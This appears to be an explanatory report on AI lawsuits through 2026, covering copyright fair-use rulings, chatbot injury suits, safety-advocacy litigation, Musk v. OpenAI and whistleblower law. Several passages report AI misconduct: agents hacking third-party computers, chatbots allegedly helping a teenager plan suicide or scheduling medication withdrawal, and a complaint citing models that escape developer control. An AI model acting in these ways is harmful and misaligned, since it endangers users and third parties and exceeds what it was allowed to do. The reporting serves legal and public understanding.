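In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on fair use within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books and scanning print books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use. But he refused to extend fair use to the millions of pirated books the company had downloaded to build a permanent library, and sent that claim towards trial.

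In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, mainly because they had offered almost no evidence that Meta's model harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Judge William Alsup had rejected that argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing books. After *Kadrey*, a plaintiff's lawyer takes a large risk by not hiring an economist to measure market harm.

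On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit issued what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The case concerned a different kind of AI, a legal search tool built by a start-up called Ross Intelligence. Ross trained it on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, a competing legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. In February 2025 the trial judge had found that Ross infringed 2,243 headnotes and had rejected its fair use defense, the ABA Journal reported. The Third Circuit affirmed that decision.

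Thomson Reuters had strong facts. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, it argued that Ross had the same purpose as Westlaw, sold its tool as a cheaper replacement, and got the content through another company after Thomson Reuters refused a licence. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

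The two sides already disagree about the decision. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), a lawyer at the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, expects the decision to cause problems for developers. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied "merger", the rule that copyright doesn't cover wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The decision binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, while the largest generative AI cases are in California and New York. The Justice Department has told a court in the OpenAI litigation that training on copyrighted writing is legal, but judges don't have to follow its view.

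### How did the Bartz settlement work?

In July 2025, Judge Alsup let the *Bartz* authors sue on behalf of a class, meaning everyone with the same claim. The final list had 482,460 works, so statutory damages could have ranged from about $362 million, at $750 per work, to $72 billion, at $150,000 per work. Anthropic agreed in August to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on 20 July 2026, gives the figures needed to work out what an owner receives:

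| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | −$18,220,000 |
| Three named plaintiffs, $15,000 each | −$45,000 |
| **Left for copyright owners** | **$1,377,538,692** |
| Per work, if owners claimed all 482,460 | $2,855 |
| Per work, for the 440,490 claimed by April 2026 | $3,127 |

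Authors often have to share this payment with their publishers. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that the whole fund goes to people who file claims, so fewer claims mean larger payments. By some estimates, fewer than 10% of eligible people take part in an average class action, so some authors had hoped for much more than $3,000. However, owners claimed 91.3% of the works.

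Much of the lawyers' work went into deciding which books belonged in the class. It covered only books with a standard book number (an ISBN, or Amazon's equivalent) whose owners had registered them in time. This required matching pirated files to registration records and finding the owners. The administrator sent notices to almost 595,000 potential class members. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, which left them free to sue on their own. People outside the class can sue too, and Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) mentions separate cases by the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul and the journalist John Carreyrou.

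The settlement leaves several questions open for future lawsuits. Class members gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed works, but kept any claims over its models' outputs and over its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

### What do copyright litigators do all day?

Defence lawyers usually start by trying to get claims dismissed. Andy Gass of Latham & Watkins recently got a court to dismiss most of two proposed class actions against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal. If enough claims survive, the case moves to discovery, which takes up most of an associate's time. Plaintiffs ask for training datasets, download logs and engineers' messages. Defence associates review those documents for privileged material, negotiate how much to hand over, and prepare engineers to testify.

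The amount of evidence can be enormous. In 2025 a panel of federal judges sent the main copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft to one judge in New York for joint pretrial work, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. The court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed, so that publishers could search them for copied articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. No team of lawyers could read that many conversations, so associates on both sides needed data scientists to design the searches.

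### Garcia v. Character Technologies, from complaint to settlement

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14. She also sued the company's two founders and Google. The complaint alleged that Setzer had become dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character.

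The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of it:

| Issue | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for claims about defects in the app, but not about ideas or expressions within it |
| Did the company owe a duty of care? | Yes, on the facts alleged, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk |
| Failure to warn | Claim may proceed |
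| Free speech defence | Not accepted "at this stage" |
| Google's liability | Claims may proceed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed |

A judge at this point assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Conway therefore decided only that Garcia's claims could go ahead, before anyone had tested the evidence.

**Product and defect.** Garcia could use strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, only if the app counted as a product. To prove a design defect, a plaintiff normally shows that the product was more dangerous than users would expect, or that a safer design was feasible. Conway pointed to design choices such as leaving out age checks and ways to report a problem. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the reasoning that these defects made the harmful conversations possible. Chambers'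 *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that courts had already treated social media platforms the same way.

In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman argues that the distinction between design and content makes no sense, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the chatbot said. This objection is serious because a chatbot's design shows mostly in its words. For now, though, plaintiffs' lawyers can follow the ruling by basing their complaints on design flaws, such as missing age checks or a system that keeps a suicidal user talking, rather than on a particular sentence from the chatbot.

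In her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia alleged that she would have kept Setzer off the app and looked for more help if she had been properly warned. The court found this enough to let the claim proceed. Goldman asks whether a company owes a warning to a parent who never used the service.

**Causation.** US courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the death, except, for example, where the defendant had a duty to prevent it. A plaintiff has to show that the death was foreseeable and that the chatbot contributed substantially to it. The plaintiff's lawyers would use the timing and content of the chats and a psychiatrist's testimony. The defence would ask for medical and school records to look for other causes. Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle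 lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A jury would have had to decide how much of that began with the app.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway let the company make this argument on its users' behalf but was not prepared to hold that the output was speech. Goldman calls that plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Even if chatbot output is speech, the company could be liable, because the First Amendment does not bar every injury claim based on speech.

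**Section 230**, a federal statute, generally stops courts from treating an internet service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum that hosts a user's post, but it fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own model writes the answers. It played no part in Conway's ruling. Developers may still raise it in other cases, especially where a chatbot repeats text from a website.

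The parties in *Garcia* settled in January 2026. ABC 17 News reported that the agreement included the founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available. The case therefore produced only one trial judge's ruling, which other judges may follow or ignore.

### What is alleged against OpenAI?

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages without ending the conversations. In its answer, OpenAI said that Adam had been suicidal before using ChatGPT, had broken its terms of use, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help. In cases like this, plaintiffs'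 lawyers want internal logs as well as the chats, because a company is in a weaker position if it detected the danger and kept the conversation going than if it missed the danger.

In one week of October 2026, private plaintiffs filed five more complaints against OpenAI and eight state attorneys general filed their own, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Some cases now involve harms other than suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off anti-seizure medicine. Causation might be easier to prove in that case, because a doctor can explain how stopping the medicine affects the body. However, a complaint is only one side's account, and the number of complaints doesn't show how often chatbots cause harm.

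### Who pays for the lawsuits?

A plaintiffs' firm charges a contingency fee, often between a third and 40% of what the client wins. The firm usually pays the expenses until the case ends and gets nothing if the case fails.

Suppose a firm expects to spend 4,000 hours on a lawsuit over a chatbot-related death that might settle for $6 million. A 40% contingency fee would be $2.4 million, or $600 an hour. If the firm has a one-in-three chance of winning, its expected fee falls to $200 an hour before unreimbursed expenses, which is a poor return for experienced trial lawyers. It can improve that return by taking many similar cases and reusing experts and legal research.

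Some firms also take money from litigation funders, investors who pay costs in return for a share of any winnings. Professional rules let the client decide whether to settle, but a client who would owe a funder much of the settlement may hold out for more. Nonprofits can also help. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three new suits against OpenAI in October, at least one of them with another firm.

In a class action, the judge sets the lawyers' fee. The *Bartz* lawyers first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million. The judge thought this would be a windfall, so she multiplied their actual and expected hours by their normal rates, which came to $27.1 million. She then multiplied that by 3.75 to reward the result and the risk of earning nothing, for a total of about $102 million. Authors Alliance calculates that the award equals about $2,953 an hour, while the lawyers' ordinary rates averaged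 about $788. The lawyers will have to wait for some of the money because they are paid as Anthropic pays into the fund, and its last payment is due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki.

Chatbot injury claims are seldom suited to class actions, because each person's history and conversations are different. Courts instead group individual suits for shared discovery and may try a few first, so that both sides can estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Privacy claims are more uniform, and one of the October suits was a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

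### What if the defendant can't pay?

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims usually rank behind lenders who hold collateral and may get only a fraction of what they are owed. A buyer can often take over the business without its old debts.

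Character.AI told the court that high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators had contributed to its failure. The costs alone were probably enough to cause it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying figures from 404 Media, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or about $7 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. The lawsuits may have made investors less willing to cover the gap.

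When Character.ai filed for bankruptcy, it planned to auction its assets. Disney had offered $20 million. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes that sum as the price of a licence, while Law360 describes it as an opening bid. The $20 million alone would not cover the company's existing debts, so people with new injury claims could expect little from it.

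This explains why Garcia's lawyers also sued Google. They argued that Google had supplied a component of the app by contributing technology and computing power, and that it had knowingly helped to distribute a dangerous product. Conway accepted both theories for the purposes of the motion. Goldman warns that the component theory could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for what other businesses build with it. That possibility gives plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to look for a richer company behind every start-up, and frontier developers a reason to control more tightly who uses their models and how.

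### Who gets hired?

Copyright defence teams recruit mainly from large firms' litigation departments. They want associates who write well, can manage a big document review and aren't afraid of technical evidence. A computer science degree helps but is not essential. An associate needs to understand, for example, the difference between a model that has memorised a passage and one that found it through a web search, because only memorisation is useful evidence about training.

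A beginner will find it hard to start alone on the plaintiffs' side, because judges appoint the lawyers who lead a class action. In *Bartz*, the court cited its chosen firms, Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey, for their experience in class actions and copyright and their willingness to go to trial. Both firms also represent clients against other AI companies. Lawyers therefore usually enter the field by joining a firm with that kind of record, often after a clerkship or a few years at a defence firm.

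Chatbot cases draw more on personal injury lawyers. Matthew Bergman spent decades on asbestos cases before turning to social media and then to chatbots, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which he founded, represented Garcia. Plaintiffs' associates interview bereaved families, preserve phones and accounts, and read months of painful conversations to look for the design decision behind them. Defence associates have to question the same families about their loss, and some good litigators will not want either job.

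Experts can work on these cases without a law degree. Computer scientists examine datasets and safety filters, economists estimate lost sales, and psychiatrists testify about causation. Lawyers find them through published research, colleagues and expert-search companies, and pay them by the hour because professional rules forbid paying a witness based on the outcome. A federal judge must exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable, so a careful academic may be more useful than a well-known critic of AI. Former employees of AI developers have valuable knowledge, but confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say.

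### Have the lawsuits changed any products?

Character.AI announced new safety measures, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline, on the day news of Garcia's suit broke in October 2024. A year later, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. By then the company faced several lawsuits, Conway's ruling, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a new Senate bill to ban AI companions for children. The suit probably contributed a good deal to the first change, at least to its timing, and was one of several pressures behind the much bigger second change.

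OpenAI responded similarly to the Raines, publishing plans for parental controls on the day they sued and releasing the controls about a month later. Engineers may well have begun the work earlier, but the lawsuit gave the company a strong reason to hurry. The effects of lawsuits and politics are also hard to separate, because Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia both testified to the Senate in September 2025, and their cases gave the senators more to ask about.

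The *Bartz* settlement did less to change how Anthropic builds its models. The company must destroy the pirated files, and it agreed to certify that it had not used them in its commercial models, according to PYMNTS. But it had started buying and scanning print books before the authors sued, and the settlement doesn't require it to withdraw or retrain any model.

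## Can lawsuits brought or joined by safety advocates reduce catastrophic risk?

Strategic litigation means suing, or joining someone else's case, to change conduct or law beyond the parties. A family that sues over a chatbot mostly wants redress for its own loss, but a nonprofit that helps the family may want a precedent that other courts will follow. Advocates do not yet have such a precedent on catastrophic risk. Their best result so far is OpenAI's decision in 2025 to leave its nonprofit in control of the company. Two attorneys general were mainly responsible for that result, and the lawsuit over the same issue failed.

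### Who brings these cases?

| Organisation | Main work | Record on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Court briefs, petitions to officials, some lawsuits | Helps represent the nonprofits that sued five developers in November 2026 |
| Encode | Lobbying for AI safety laws | Filed a brief in Musk's case against OpenAI |
| Tech Justice Law Project | Lawsuits for people harmed by technology | Brought the *Garcia* case and several against OpenAI |
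| Center for Humane Technology | Research and public advocacy | Helped to launch cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google |
| Public Citizen | Consumer advocacy on many subjects | Plaintiff in the November 2026 suit |

Only LASST and Encode focus mainly on the largest risks, and both are tiny. Encode had three staff in late 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) describes LASST as the first nonprofit of its kind for safe AI. LASST's head, Tyler Whitmer, spent more than 15 years at the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The other groups' AI cases have mostly concerned harm to individual users, which the Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* calls "psychosocial". Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes a strategy of applying old doctrines such as product liability.

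LASST's job advertisement *Lawyer* (2026) describes the daily work as looking for cases worth joining, drafting briefs, filing public records requests and working with scientists. LASST wanted at least three years of litigation or other court experience, which could include a clerkship. It offered $150,000 to $180,000, less than a first-year associate earns at the biggest firms.

Much of this work consists of amicus briefs, which are written arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case. A group can file one without having been injured itself, and a brief takes weeks rather than the years a lawsuit takes. In July 2026, for example, LASST and 28 scholars and civil society groups defended a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). xAI argues that the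 law violates the First Amendment. If xAI won on broad grounds, developers could try the same argument against SB 53's requirement that they publish safety frameworks.

Courts are also making law on AI agents in ordinary commercial disputes. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, to stop Perplexity's agent from shopping on Amazon's site for users. The Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that an appeals court lifted the order, reasoning that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the tool's help. That reasoning doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent breaks into a computer that no user mentioned. A safety group would have good reason to file a brief in such a case.

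### Why is it so hard to sue over a future disaster?

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. The plaintiff must have a concrete injury, or face an imminent one, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls. The Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs couldn't create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical danger. The Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead.

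A plaintiff who fears that a future model will help terrorists start a pandemic has to predict that the developer will build it, that its safeguards will fail, that terrorists will use it successfully and that the disease will reach them. Even a 10% chance of all this would be a terrible risk, but a judge may well call it speculative. Everybody also shares this danger, and judges tend to leave shared dangers to legislatures. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff pointed out that AI leaders acknowledge existential risks. Their warnings help prove that the danger is real, but not that it is imminent or particular to one plaintiff. Lawyers doubt that anyone can sue before a disaster happens, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

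State courts can set looser rules on standing, which helps to explain why four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which private plaintiffs can use only if they have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Dino (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from planned work to address threats from the companies' systems. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted diverted staff time as a loss, as long as the organisation was responding to the practice itself and not just preparing to sue. The nonprofits therefore have a decent argument for standing in state court, but would probably lose on standing in federal court.

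Winning the case is another matter. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
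- releasing models that can get out of their developers' control

The nonprofits want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from autonomously researching such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The judge would have to define "more capable" and then enforce that limit at five of the world's most complex companies. An order against deploying agents that hack third parties would be easier to justify. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with examples of such hacking, including the attack by OpenAI's agents in July.

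The groups also quote the companies' own warnings. Anthropic, for example, warned in its stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities lawyers include such warnings to protect the company from lawsuits by investors, but here the warnings help other plaintiffs.

### Which other legal routes are there?

| Route | Who can use it | Main difficulty |
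|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | Governments; private people who suffer a special injury | Courts disagree about whether it covers lawful products |
| Consumer protection | Attorneys general; some private plaintiffs | It fits false claims about safety better than secret internal models |
| Charity law | Attorneys general; sometimes donors or directors | It helps only where a charity holds assets or control, as at OpenAI |
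| Corporate law | Shareholders | Courts usually defer to directors |
| Petition to an attorney general | Anyone | The attorney general can ignore it |

The November plaintiffs combine the first two, arguing that the companies compete unfairly by creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). This may spare them from proving the special injury that private plaintiffs normally must show in a public nuisance case.

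Corporate law may become more useful to safety advocates if AI developers go public. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce that duty if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%, so a few wealthy supporters of an advocacy group could qualify. But a company can stop being a public benefit corporation. LASST searched xAI's corporate filings and found that it no longer was one, although it had told at least one court that it was.

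Attorneys general can avoid many of these problems because state statutes authorise them to sue for the public. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that Florida asked a judge in September 2026 to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Bernard and Hendrix note that these eight states share counsel but filed separately, so OpenAI has to defend similar claims before several judges.

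After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reports. The request may have contributed, but OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of its agents' attacks, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and donated $38 million in its first years. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. In August 2024, Musk sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a federal court in California, and later added Microsoft. The original claims included fraud, breach of contract and racketeering. The two that mattered at trial were breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI's leaders had used donations for a purpose the donor never agreed to, and unjust enrichment.

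Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Ruwitch (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

The safety groups joined because of a plan OpenAI published in December 2024. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have received shares in a new public benefit corporation but would no longer have controlled it. Encode filed an amicus brief supporting Musk's request for a preliminary injunction against the plan. In the brief, which LASST helped write, Encode argued that directors who had to consider investors' returns would be less free to put safety first.

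In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to file another amicus brief, offering first-hand evidence that Encode lacked. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company's leaders had cited this control to recruit staff.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already refused the injunction in March 2025 but offered a quick trial, which began in April 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk announced an appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". He is right that the jury never reached the merits, according to the verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).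 But appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge said there was "substantial" evidence for this one, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

So after almost two years the case left no precedent on when a charity may hand control to a business. It also shows the disadvantages of depending on somebody else's lawsuit. Encode couldn't choose when to sue or who the plaintiff was, and OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout the trial that Musk was trying to slow down a rival, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI also used the case to subpoena Encode and several other nonprofits, asking about their links to Musk, among other things. A sheriff's deputy delivered Encode's subpoena to its general counsel's home. Answering a subpoena is a heavy burden for a staff of three.

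### What changed OpenAI's restructuring?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | The attorneys general of Delaware and California ask OpenAI about its plans |
| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI publishes the plan; Encode files its brief |
| 4 March 2025 | The judge refuses the injunction |
| April 2025 | Former employees file their brief; a coalition writes to both attorneys general |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI says that the nonprofit will keep control |
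| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes the restructuring on terms agreed with both attorneys general |
| 18 May 2026 | Musk loses at trial |

OpenAI changed its plan a year before the verdict and two months after defeating the request that Encode had supported. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had real power over the company because both states supervise charitable assets. When OpenAI announced the change, it credited talks with the two offices and with civic leaders.

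Under the final terms, the nonprofit appoints the directors of the business. Its safety committee can halt a release, and the directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. But the nonprofit owns only about a quarter of the business, and investors' profits are no longer capped. Whether these terms make a catastrophe less likely depends on whether the committee will stop a valuable product.

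Advocates claim some of the credit. LASST says that Encode's brief turned the restructuring into a public question about safety and started the campaign against it, and that the coalition's letters helped to convince OpenAI. The Berkman Klein Center also credits the letters with helping to win "major concessions", but only in a speaker's biography. The official inquiries came before the briefs, so the briefs can't have started them. The briefs probably helped to build the coalition, and the letters gave the attorneys general arguments and evidence of public support. But OpenAI would have had much less reason to give way without the two offices' legal powers.

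### Would more lawsuits make developers safer?

Some people who work on AI safety think suing developers is a mistake. They argue that a company being sued concentrates on what it can defend in court, and that this is a poor guide to whether a much more capable system will stay under control. Experts don't agree on how to build such a system safely, so judges have no settled standard to apply. The critics also expect rich companies to absorb their losses, and safety staff to stop talking to groups that help sue their employer. Staff may be particularly suspicious if they think a case about a teenager's death is really meant to slow AI down.

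Defenders reply that this argument would protect almost any large company, and that the developers have no proven method either. They value the documents that discovery brings out and expect lawsuits to inform voters, investors and legislators. They add that if a company would cut off safety groups over a well-founded case, those groups never had much influence there.

**Tobacco litigation** provides evidence for both sides. Cigarette companies had lawyers supervise some research so they could claim it was privileged. At the trial in *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1988), a former Liggett scientist testified that the company had developed a less harmful cigarette but dropped it on lawyers' advice, because selling it would imply that its other cigarettes were dangerous. An AI developer could withhold the results of a worrying safety test for similar reasons.

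But litigation also exposed what the industry knew. Individual smokers who sued won almost nothing for 40 years. States began suing in 1994, and in 1998 the tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, restrict advertising and make millions of internal documents public. Smoking among US high school students fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. Higher taxes and anti-smoking campaigns contributed too, though the settlement pushed up prices and paid for some of the campaigns. Congress did not give a federal agency power over tobacco products until 2009.

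The opioid cases show that even a large settlement can come late. Drug companies, distributors and pharmacies agreed to pay more than $50 billion, and the three biggest distributors had to set up a shared system to detect suspicious orders. Most of these deals came after 2020, when prescriptions had been falling for years and illegal fentanyl was causing most of the deaths. The main legal theory, public nuisance, had mixed results in court. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment in 2021, and Ohio's rejected the theory in 2024. Defendants still settled because they couldn't be sure of winning everywhere.

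**Climate** litigation is the closest comparison for the November suit, because both concern a future harm that everyone shares. In *Urgenda*, Dutch courts ordered their government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. The Netherlands narrowly met that target, with help from the pandemic. Orders against companies have been less durable. In 2021 a Dutch court told Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but an appeals court removed that target in 2024. In *Juliana*, an American appeals court accepted in 2020 that young plaintiffs had suffered real injuries, but dismissed the case because it thought judges couldn't supervise a national climate policy. Judges may react similarly to a request to supervise frontier AI.

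The defenders are right about discovery, but the tobacco litigation suggests its benefits depend on how the case ends. Parties often keep documents confidential, and a private settlement can leave them that way. Musk's case revealed a good deal about OpenAI's management, including a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, which former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever described in a deposition. The public learned much less about the dangers of OpenAI's models. A lawyer who wants safety evidence has to ask for test results and incident logs, and find a client who will insist on publishing them.

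These industries offer little evidence about how lawsuits affect relations with safety staff. The brief from 12 former employees shows that some insiders welcome litigation, but they had already left when they filed it. The critics' worry applies more to a broad campaign against all developers than to a case about one documented incident.

Lawsuits can also discourage caution. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that antitrust plaintiffs are suing developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

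For anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years, the biggest problem with lawsuits is that they are slow. Musk's case took 21 months to reach a verdict, even with an accelerated trial, and the tobacco and opioid cases took much longer. If dangerous systems are that close, a small group would use its time better by petitioning an attorney general who already has an open investigation than by filing its own lawsuit.

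## How do lawyers represent whistleblowers and employees at AI developers?

Employees of frontier developers often learn about dangerous behaviour in a model well before any regulator does. If they disclose it, they can lose their jobs and shares, and the company may sue them. Their lawyers advise on what they may disclose and to whom, negotiate the terms on which they leave, and sue if the employer retaliates. Most of this is ordinary employment and whistleblower law. Clients from AI developers are unusual mainly because the danger they want to report may be legal.

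### Why do employees need their own lawyer?

Employees at AI developers normally sign confidentiality agreements that cover almost everything they see at work. Much of their pay comes as shares, which at a private company they can usually sell only when the company allows it. An employee who wants to criticise the company may therefore have most of their savings in it.

Trade secret law adds the risk of a lawsuit or prosecution. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or safety nonprofits. It also doesn't help much when an employee thinks a model is dangerous but can't name a law that the company has broken.

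### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

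Within days, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the non-disparagement promise from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to press coverage, since the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. A month later, anonymous whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators.

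California's SB 53 now prohibits frontier developers from making contracts that stop their safety staff from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, according to the text on FindLaw. A promise not to criticise the company in public is probably still legal if the employee gets something in return, so lawyers continue to read exit papers closely.

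### Which reports does the law protect?

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law, including SB 53 | Government, managers, colleagues who can fix the problem |
| California SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, even lawful ones | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can fix the problem |
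| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific public dangers | Managers; public bodies, usually after telling the employer |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Securities violations and some kinds of fraud | Managers, federal agencies, Congress |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | Securities violations | SEC |
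| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | The company, authorities, sometimes the public |

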